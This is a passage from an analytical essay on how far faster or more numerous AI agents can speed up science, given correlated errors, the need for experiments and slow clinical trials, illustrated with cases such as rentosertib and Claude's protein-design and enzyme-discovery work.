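*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's work in 1965. With a correlation r of 0.2, both 1,000 and 10,000 agents are worth about 5 independent ones. As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Copies of a model can give very similar answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among a model's answers. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to fewer than two independent agents.

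Voting has a similar limit. Under a formula in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), if each voter is wrong on 30 percent of questions and the voters' underlying tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.2, adding more voters lowers the majority's error rate only to about 12 percent. If their errors were independent, the rate would fall toward zero.

Using different models helps only partly, because they also make some of the same mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on questions with two possible answers. A statistical model that allowed for shared errors predicted the performance of committees on new questions better than one that assumed errors were independent.

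Shared mistakes matter much less when answers can be checked, because one correct answer is enough. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a valid proof, and all the agents that fail make the same mistake. A vote would almost certainly choose the mistake, but a proof-checking program would reject it and accept a valid proof even if only one agent found it.

| Agents | Pairs | Effective number of opinions, r = 0.2 | Effective number of opinions, r = 0.53 | Chance that at least one finds the proof |
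|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 99.995% |

The last column assumes that the agents' attempts are independent. If all the copies have the same blind spot, none will find the proof. Suppose a model has no chance on 20 percent of problems, and each copy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance on the rest. One copy will solve 0.08 percent of the problems, and 10,000 copies will solve almost 80 percent. The shared blind spot limits the team to 80 percent, but copying still multiplies the number of solved problems by about a thousand.

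Agents that influence one another too much can lose even this advantage. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research that links dense communication among agents to premature agreement on scientific ideas, a problem that Derex and Mesoudi also describe in human groups. OpenAI may have reduced this problem by letting groups work separately before they shared ideas.

The advantage also depends on having a quick and reliable way to check the copies' work. No program can quickly confirm that a ten-year business plan will succeed. Ten thousand copies could write many plans, but if they all recommended the same one, their agreement would be little better evidence than the opinion of a few copies.

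### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four ways of organising a team, for 260 combinations in all. Each team had about the same total computation as the single agent.

Teams did best on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. One agent could study news and regulation, a second could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. A team with a coordinator scored 63 percent on average, compared with 35 percent for a single agent.

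Teams of AI agents did worst at planning in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Single agents scored 57 percent and teams 17 to 35 percent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

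Results on the other tasks were closer. Teams were up to 9 percent better than a single agent at finding information on the web, but teams whose members never communicated were 35 percent worse. All the teams were slightly worse at fixing software. On average over the whole experiment, using a team made almost no difference. The most robust finding was that teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

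Agents clearly benefited from checking one another's work. Teams with a coordinator or discussion among members made 23 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams with neither made slightly more. Mixing different models was less clearly useful. In a preliminary test on web searches, mixed teams with a coordinator scored about 13 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. These results give little support to the idea that a diverse group of models will outperform copies of the best one.

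The fixed budget explains much of the harm. A team's turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so Kim, Gu and colleagues project 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, while each of the ten could use only about 31. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team used around 13 million tokens per agent. The experiment is therefore useful for deciding whether to divide a fixed amount of computation among several agents, but much less useful for predicting what a company could achieve by paying for thousands more.

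A team cannot divide steps that have to follow one another among its members. If a project takes one agent 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours consist of such steps, ten agents could finish in 190 hours at best and 10,000 agents in just over 100. Extra copies could not shorten those 100 hours, but a model that thought twice as fast could cut them to 50.

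## What reasoning can settle without new experiments

A model that thinks faster saves time only on the steps that consist of thinking. If a project takes 100 hours and 50 of them are spent waiting for an experiment to finish, a model that thinks a million times faster would still need at least 50 hours. How often scientists have to wait like this depends on how much they can work out from the evidence they already have.

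### Kelly's argument against thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly accepted that machines may become smarter than people, perhaps well before 2045, but predicted that not much would happen the day after they did. He was answering a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, it receives parts that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

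Kelly objected that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could learn how cells age just by reading every published paper, because the papers do not contain the necessary measurements, and the cells in any new experiment will age at their own pace. Even if physicists became a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a machine that smashes particles together at high energy. Kelly expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, but thought physical processes would often limit how fast research could go.

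In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the argument on The Technium, Kelly adds imagination, persistence and experience to what science needs besides intelligence. This weakens his case, because a machine could be imaginative, and a program will persist for as long as someone runs it. But even a very good mind cannot produce experimental data by thinking.

Sosin makes a similar argument in his essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, which Sébastien summarises in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*. Sosin thinks reasoning fills in the gaps between known facts. That is enough in law, mathematics and programming, but in biology, materials science and economics someone still has to build the prototype or run the trial. He expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but not overnight.

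Probability theory gives an exact version of the argument. Let H₁ and H₂ be rival hypotheses, and let D be all the data anyone has. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The last factor is the odds before anyone looks at the data, and the middle factor compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. Suppose two theories of particle physics make identical predictions at every energy physicists have observed and differ only at higher energies. The middle factor is then 1, so the data do not change the odds, however well anyone thinks about them. Physicists would need observations at higher energies to choose between the theories.

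A better mind could still make progress in two ways. It might notice that the theories disagree about the old data, because one of them predicts a small effect that instruments recorded but nobody looked for. It might also have better grounds for the odds it gives each theory before considering the data, such as Solomonoff induction's preference for simpler theories. Kelly is right about theories that fit the existing data equally well, but he does not estimate how many important questions involve such theories.

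Reasoning can do much more than fill gaps between known facts, but it can also fail, as the work of the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier shows. In 1846 he calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune on their first night of looking, within a degree of where he had predicted. In 1859 he used much the same reasoning to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for another planet that does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the anomaly in 1915. Astronomers needed telescopes to find out which of Le Verrier's conclusions was right.

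### What a fast, careful mind could infer

Yudkowsky made the opposite case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, about one star per second, and over a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 binary digits, which form a single picture from a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years, and by the fifth, Earth's scientists understand the other universe well enough to predict almost exactly what they will see.

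Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame (about a tenth of a second on an ordinary webcam). He argues that humans seem to need far more data partly because they do not spend ten years thinking about each frame.

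New data matter more in the story than this moral suggests. After ten years of work on the first picture, scientists still cannot decide between two leading theories. The first 128 digits of the second picture count heavily against one theory, and the third picture forces a major revision of the other. As Kelly would expect, the scientists need new observations to decide between the theories they have thought up, though far fewer than real scientists would need.

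The computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes the claim about the apple. He agrees that the first few frames could reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, a very good reasoner might infer that it is a solid object in three dimensions, and a few more frames would suggest that it falls with constant acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More raw data also doesn't always mean more useful information. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is no more informative than one from a toy camera.

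A webcam also cannot detect that apples attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as much. Someone who knew nothing about the Earth would see two apples fall side by side without moving closer together, which seems to count against Newton's theory that all masses attract. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, but he needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a rod hung from a fine wire, all enclosed to keep out draughts.

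Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit is about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the Sun bends passing starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree. titotal illustrates his argument with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both were generated by computer programs that include neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

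Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be one theory under consideration, and perhaps not the favourite. That is plausible for a mind that could list every simple theory, especially since one of Einstein's starting points was that all objects fall at the same rate. titotal asks whether the mind would have good reason to believe the theory and use it, which three frames of a falling apple would not provide.

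A real AI would also have far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges, and prior knowledge can make a small amount of new data very informative. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do so only because they had seen better pictures of him; otherwise, even a perfect photograph would not have been enough. Similarly, an AI that knew all of published physics might learn a great deal from one new measurement, even if a mind that had seen only an apple would learn little from it.

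### Evidence that nobody has used

People have often had everything they needed for an invention and still failed to make it. *Think Twice* argues that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first well-documented flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, which used about 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nobody made gearwork as complex for more than 1,400 years afterward.

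These examples suggest that a better mind could have discovered more using what people already had. But the ancients may have lacked cheap cloth or enough skilled metalworkers, not just ideas. An ancient inventor would also have had to build a balloon and see whether it flew, though the test flight would have taken only minutes.

Modern data contain many possible patterns that nobody has examined. If a hospital records 1,000 measurements for each patient, there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three that might together predict a disease. A machine could check them all. But even if no group of three had any real connection with the disease, a statistical test that gives a false alarm one time in a thousand would pick out about 166,000 of them.

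Researchers can remove most false alarms without collecting new data if they hold back some of the data they already have. In Yudkowsky's story, brilliant students see only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows, form a theory, and then check how well it predicts the other 224. The hospital's researchers could likewise search one third of the patient records and test what they found on each of the other two thirds in turn. The first test would reduce the 166,000 false alarms to about 166, and the second would probably remove the rest.

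This kind of checking can confirm a pattern but often cannot reveal its cause. If patients who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help, or people who look after their health may be more likely to take vitamins. If both explanations predict the same hospital records, more thinking about those records would not tell them apart, but an experiment that gives the vitamin to randomly chosen people would.

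To find out how much unused knowledge old evidence contains, researchers can train an AI only on old writing and see whether it can make later discoveries. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is not reliable, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Talkie's developers also avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages, since these can insert present-day facts into old text.

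If a model trained only on old data, such as Talkie, made a later discovery, that would be good evidence that the old data were sufficient. A better reasoner might still succeed with the same data if the model failed. Talkie is small by current standards, so its failures would be little evidence of what a superintelligence could infer.

The researcher Zahavy gives a different reason why an AI might fail. The Decoder reports that he thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have invented those assumptions, because no existing text provided a template for them. If he is right, the obstacle is the way these models think, and a better mind could overcome it. General relativity supports Yudkowsky to some extent, because astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for more than fifty years and the missing step was a new idea.

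### Simulation in place of experiment

A simulation can completely replace an experiment only when it has the right laws, accurate starting conditions and enough computing power. Engineers usually have all three when they calculate whether a bridge will carry its load, so they do not build trial bridges to find out which designs collapse.

A simulation can't reveal a law that is missing from it. Someone could spend a century dropping virtual apples in the program that produced titotal's picture and never discover general relativity. For the same reason, a simulation based on today's particle physics cannot show what an unknown particle would do. Physicists can simulate many possible new particles, but they need an experiment to find out which, if any, exist.

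In other cases scientists know the laws but can't do the exact calculation because it is too large. An exact quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, generally requires 2^n numbers. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need about 2 × 10^90, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which are excellent for some molecules and poor for others. A better mind could help a lot here by finding better approximations.

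Most practical questions can be answered without a perfect simulation of the universe. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without knowing the position of every rock on the Moon. Sosin's point that the smallest object that could perfectly simulate the universe is the universe itself matters more for chaotic systems such as the weather.

Kelly accepts that a simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but says scientists would still have to compare it with real cells at the speed of real cells. Scientists can sometimes avoid this kind of wait by using old records. Meteorologists can test a new weather model in an afternoon against forty years of recorded weather, but there are no such records for a drug that nobody has taken.

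Even a simulation that makes mistakes can save a laboratory many tests. Suppose 100 of a million candidate materials have a useful property, and a simulation accepts 90 percent of the useful ones and 1 percent of the others. It would pass 90 useful materials and 9,999 useless ones, so the laboratory would have to test 10,089 materials instead of a million. If better programmers reduced the false acceptance rate to 0.01 percent, only about 190 materials would remain, and nearly half would be useful. The laboratory would still have to test those materials to find the useful ones, and each test would take as long as before.

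When an AI searches harder through a flawed simulation, the candidates that look best are often those whose quality the simulation overestimates most. Suppose the real differences among a million materials follow a bell curve, and the simulation's errors follow one with the same spread. The material that looks best will then, on average, be only half as far above the mean as it appears.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a test of whether AI agents can cope with this problem. According to the newsletter writer Jack Clark, an agent must measure how a material responds to heat, using experiments it designs and a simulator that may be too coarse or physically wrong. The agent must report a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. An agent that trusts a bad simulator too much may give a narrow range around the wrong answer.

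### Counting the necessary tests

When researchers do need experiments, greater intelligence can reduce how many they need. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. Whether that is possible depends on how much each experiment can reveal.

If exactly one of eight blood samples contains a virus, someone who tests them one at a time may need seven tests. Three tests are always enough if they number the samples in binary, from 000 to 111, and test three mixtures. The first mixture contains a little blood from every sample whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. If the first and third mixtures test positive and the second tests negative, the infected sample is number 101.

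The same method works for any set of hypotheses if suitable tests exist. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so telling apart that many equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 tests, even if the tests never give a wrong answer. Checking the hypotheses one by one would take about 524,000 tests on average. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky states the general limit that one extra bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

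If each test takes a month and the researchers run one at a time, the good method takes 20 months and the bad one nearly 44,000 years. The researchers can design all 20 tests in advance, since the question about the seventh digit does not depend on the answer about the sixth. With enough equipment, they could run all the tests at once and finish in a month. However intelligent they were, they could not finish sooner without a quicker test.

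Existing evidence can further reduce the number of tests needed. If a careful analysis of old data eliminated all but 1,024 of the hypotheses, ten tests would be enough. That would save the cost of ten experiments, but it would save ten months only if the researchers had to run the tests in sequence instead of all at once.

Few real experiments divide the possibilities into equal halves. If every available test gave a positive result for only 1 percent of the remaining hypotheses, researchers would need about 250 tests on average. If tests divided the hypotheses equally but gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, researchers would need at least about 38 to be nearly certain of the result. They could save time by finding tests that divide the hypotheses more evenly or by making the tests more reliable.

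Some tests also have to wait for others. Nobody can test an engine made from a new alloy until someone has made the alloy. If the 20 tests came in four groups of five, and each group depended on the results of the one before, the work would take at least four months. Running more tests at once would not shorten the work, but a cleverer plan with fewer stages would.

### Luuk's search model

Luuk's search model assumes that researchers test one hypothesis at a time and that an agent with intelligence β chooses a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r, where r is the fraction of hypotheses that are productive. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the probability is 0.91 for an agent with β = 0.9 and 0.19 for an agent with β = 0.1, so the first agent finds productive hypotheses 4.8 times as fast. If only one in a thousand is productive, it is 8.9 times as fast, close to the ceiling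 of 9. If nine in ten are productive, the two agents are almost equal, because even random choices usually succeed.

Luuk's simulation makes the search more realistic in some respects. The agent faces 100 real hypotheses, ten of which it already knows, and nine useless ones for every real one. It cannot test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others, much as nobody could test an engine before its alloy existed. Confirming one hypothesis can also change the value of others. Each test takes one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. The table gives the average time an agent took to make all the improvements it could find.

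| Agent | β | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost random | 0.0009 | 814 | 80,626 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser | 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

The superintelligent agent is about nine times as fast as the ordinary one, whether the tests are physical or digital. But it takes almost eleven times as long with physical tests as the ordinary agent takes with digital ones. On these assumptions, a research team would gain more from making its tests a hundred times faster than from adding a superintelligent colleague.

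The ceiling of 9, however, comes from the definition of β, not from any fact about research. β is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one that starts at 0.1. If ordinary scientists were at 0.001, the ceiling would be 1,000. Luuk includes agents with very low values of β, but nobody has measured β for real scientists, so we cannot use the model to estimate how much faster than them a superintelligence would be.

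The model also gives each hypothesis its own test. In the counting example, the better method is about 26,000 times as fast as checking hypotheses one by one, because each test gives evidence about all of them. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would add little, since the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But the perfect chooser still confirms at most one hypothesis per test, and a better experiment might confirm several.

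Running tests in parallel could change the results even more. The perfect chooser takes 902 units to run about nine physical tests one after another. If none of these tests depended on another, an agent could run them together and finish in 100 units. With enough equipment, an unintelligent agent could do equally well by testing everything at once, so parallel testing can also make intelligence less valuable. Luuk replies that parallel tests do not make any single test shorter and that tests often depend on earlier results. Both points are true, but parallel testing could still save a lot of time where only a few steps depend on one another.

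Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest structural assumption. He points out that a faster testing method would itself need testing before anyone could rely on it. But researchers would need to do that only once. If it took 100 units of time to check a method that cut each later test from 100 units to 10, the check and nine tests would take 190 units, compared with 900 using the old method, and each further test would save another 90.

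The agent also cannot reach an answer by reasoning from old data, because it counts a hypothesis as known only after testing it. In practice, people act on conclusions they have not tested directly. In 1945, American physicists were so confident in the design of their uranium bomb that they never tested a complete one before its use at Hiroshima. Their confidence rested on many smaller experiments with uranium. The plutonium bomb had a more complicated design, and they did not trust their calculations enough to use it without a full test.

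## How experiments set the pace in biology, chemistry and medicine

How long scientists wait for a result varies widely by field. A chemist who mixes two compounds in the morning often knows by the next day what they produced. Biologists have to wait for living things to grow. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, but human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so experiments on them often take weeks. Mice need nine to eleven weeks from conception to maturity. A trial of a drug for a disease that progresses slowly takes years.

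With round figures for each field, a researcher who waits for each result before starting the next test could do this many in ten years:

| Kind of test | Time per test | Tests in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 1 day | 3,650 |
| Experiment on human cells | 3 weeks | about 170 |
| Experiment on two generations of mice | 5 months | 24 |
| Late clinical trial | 3 years | 3 |

A chemist can tolerate bad guesses because each one wastes only a day, but a bad guess in medicine can waste three years. Slow tests therefore make good judgement more valuable and fast thinking less so.

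### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company did this. One program ranked possible targets using data on gene activity in patients' tissue, known connections between proteins, and the text of papers and grant applications. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program proposed molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made and tested some of them. The early molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver extracts broke them down too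 quickly, so the team had to improve them. The work from target to chosen candidate took about 18 months. It cost about $2 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*.

The later steps took much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | AI identifies the target |
| February 2021 | Insilico chooses the molecule |
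| 2021–2022 | First tests in healthy volunteers |
| Spring 2023 | Phase 2a begins in patients |
| August 2024 | The last patient completes Phase 2a |
| September 9, 2026 | First patient receives the drug in Phase 3 |
| 2029–2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

The last row comes from the trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, who expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). On that schedule, rentosertib would have taken ten or eleven years. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* says a new drug usually takes more than ten years, so the total would not be unusually short.

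AI did make the first stage faster. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a chosen molecule. Rentosertib took 18 months, one to two and a half years less than that average. The company has since cut its own average to 13 months, which would have saved rentosertib another five months out of more than a decade of development.

Much of the remaining time is spent recruiting patients and preparing trials rather than waiting for biological effects. In Phase 2a each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted more than a year because 22 hospitals needed nine months to recruit 71 patients. Phase 3 will treat 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks each. If each centre recruits as quickly as in Phase 2a, enrolment will take about 19 months, and the last patient will finish a year later. Together, enrolment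 and treatment make up about two and a half years of Xu's estimate. Doubling the number of centres would save more than nine months. Another two years passed between the end of Phase 2a and the first dose in Phase 3. Better planning might have shortened that gap, though part of it was spent analysing the results and designing the next trial.

The trial must last 52 weeks because its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. A blood test might eventually show within weeks whether a drug works. In Phase 2a, patients with larger drops in a blood protein involved in making collagen also tended to gain more lung capacity, but researchers would first need long trials to confirm that this link is reliable.

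The results so far show why a larger trial is necessary. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day had gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 186. The 17 on placebo had lost an average of 20 millilitres, with an interval from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The data are encouraging, but reasoning about 12 weeks of results from 35 people cannot establish whether the drug works over a year.

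### Thinking faster and choosing better

One way intelligence can speed up drug development is by shortening the time spent thinking. Suppose a programme takes ten years, with three spent on thinking and seven on tests. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave seven years of tests, so the programme would finish only about 1.4 times as fast.

If researchers chose better drug candidates, they would need fewer trial programmes for each approval, even if their thinking took as long as before. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches approval, so each approval takes about ten programmes on average. If the success rate rose to 50 percent, it would take two, although each trial would still take as long.

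| | Years per programme | Programmes per approval | Total programme-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Instant thinking | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| Better choice | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Both | 7 | 2 | 14 |

The table overstates the time lost to failure, because many drugs fail well before the full ten years. Even so, choosing better drug candidates clearly matters more here than speed.

Choosing better drugs to develop saves calendar time only when programmes run one after another. An industry that runs ten programmes at once will wait ten years for its first approval whether its success rate is 10 percent or 50 percent. It can expect one new drug from the ten at the lower rate and five at the higher. The higher rate would give patients more drugs, but it would not shorten the wait for any particular one.

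There is good evidence that AI improves choices early in the process. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. It succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test three to five designs for each success instead of about eight. The design work had taken specialists weeks or months per target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, one version of the test gave the models 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to running about 260 AI chips continuously.

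Most drug candidates that bind to their target still fail later, often because blocking the target doesn't help patients. In a 2024 review of molecules that AI had helped discover, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40 percent passed, close to the historical average. The Phase 2 figure is uncertain because only about ten molecules had got that far, and the AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026. But nobody has yet shown that AI can produce anything like the jump from 10 to 50 percent.

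### A discovery in existing data

Some biological questions need no new experiment at first, because public databases contain far more DNA than anyone has examined. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in one of them. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. About 950 agents spent 21.5 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists.

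An AI agent found a repeating pattern while reading raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system or published paper, and reported the find to Anthropic's scientists. The enzyme belongs to viruses that infect bacteria, and next to its gene are 3 to 21 copies of a stretch of DNA. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional search programs can miss such patterns because they sort sequences by features chosen in advance. Human experts can notice unexpected features but cannot read billions of sequences.

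Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis takes an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. But the agents may have had a head start. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he first found the same enzymes in 2022 and has studied them with colleagues since. He had shared drafts of his unpublished work with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them.

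Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He thinks the company's scientists probably guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases, and four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas. If Mestre is right, the 21.5 hours do not include all the human thinking behind the result. But the dispute does not change the fact that the enzymes could be found in old data, since Mestre had also found them by searching for new reverse transcriptases.

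Finding the system was much quicker than understanding it. As of early October, nobody at Anthropic knew what it did. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce separate short RNAs, which in an earlier experiment by other researchers made up as much as 8 percent of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme was active or that it acted on these RNAs. The Copenhagen team had worked on the enzymes for four years without publishing its findings.

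The length of each test does not fully explain this delay, because viruses like these infect a cell within minutes and bacteria grow overnight. Finding out what an unknown enzyme does takes a series of experiments, each based on the results of the last, and someone has to carry them out. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* notes that people still do this work at Anthropic. A robot that could run the experiments day and night would help, though it could not make the bacteria grow faster.

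### What automated laboratories shorten

Robots save time on handling, measuring and waiting for staff. Suppose an experiment on cells takes 14 days of growth and two days of handling. A robot that did the handling in two hours would shorten it from 16 days to about 14. If a chemical reaction takes half an hour and needs three hours of handling, a robot that did the handling in six minutes would make the whole experiment almost six times as fast. A robot can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a technician usually works about 40.

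The largest measured gains come from running tests in parallel. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, which would have taken about a century at one mixture a day. The best result made one test protein for 40 percent less than the best earlier method. People still prepared some materials and supervised the equipment. The rounds had to run in sequence because GPT-5 used the results of each to plan the next.

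A better experimental design can also shorten the test itself. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University changed how its automated chemistry laboratory collects data. Such a laboratory usually sends chemicals through a narrow tube, waits up to an hour for the reaction to settle, and then takes one measurement. The group instead changed the mixture continuously and measured it every half second, which produced at least ten times as much data in the same time. The chemicals reacted no faster, but the researchers no longer had to wait for each reaction to settle. Luuk's search model assumes a fixed test time, so it leaves out improvements of this kind.

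Measurement is becoming faster in biology too. For the binder tests, Anthropic used instruments from Carterra that measure many protein designs against many targets at once. In one run, Claude's best design for a particular target bound more than ten times as tightly as the winner of an earlier design competition. SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* reports that the instruments need as little as 1 percent of the sample that older systems use, though this figure comes from the manufacturer.

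Automated labs can also produce mistakes quickly. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, most of them supposedly new. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. The robots had mixed and heated powders around the clock, but the dispute was over how to interpret the results, which requires judgement.

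Investors are betting that AI and robots can soon run the whole cycle. *Why The Singularity Suddenly Feels Real* (daveshap, 2026) describes Lila Sciences, a company valued at more than $1.3 billion, which is building laboratories where AI proposes experiments and machines run them continuously. That valuation reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence of results. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. His objection applies mainly to work like Anthropic's on the unknown enzyme, where each experiment may differ from the last. Testing 36,000 mixtures suits a robot very well because it repeats the same few movements.

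### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of how much AI could speed up biology is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a task would yield if those doing it were a little smarter. He says the answer depends on the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, the constraints that people and laws impose, and the laws of physics. He expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them over time. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that experiments and institutions would leave it little to do.

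He predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing, and that small numbers of very able people made them, often long after they had become possible. More talent should therefore produce such discoveries faster. He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

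The forecast depends on f, the share of the time to a discovery taken up by steps that nobody can speed up. The greatest possible speedup is 1/f, so a tenfold speedup requires f to be no more than 10 percent. In the ten-year drug programme, f is 70 percent.

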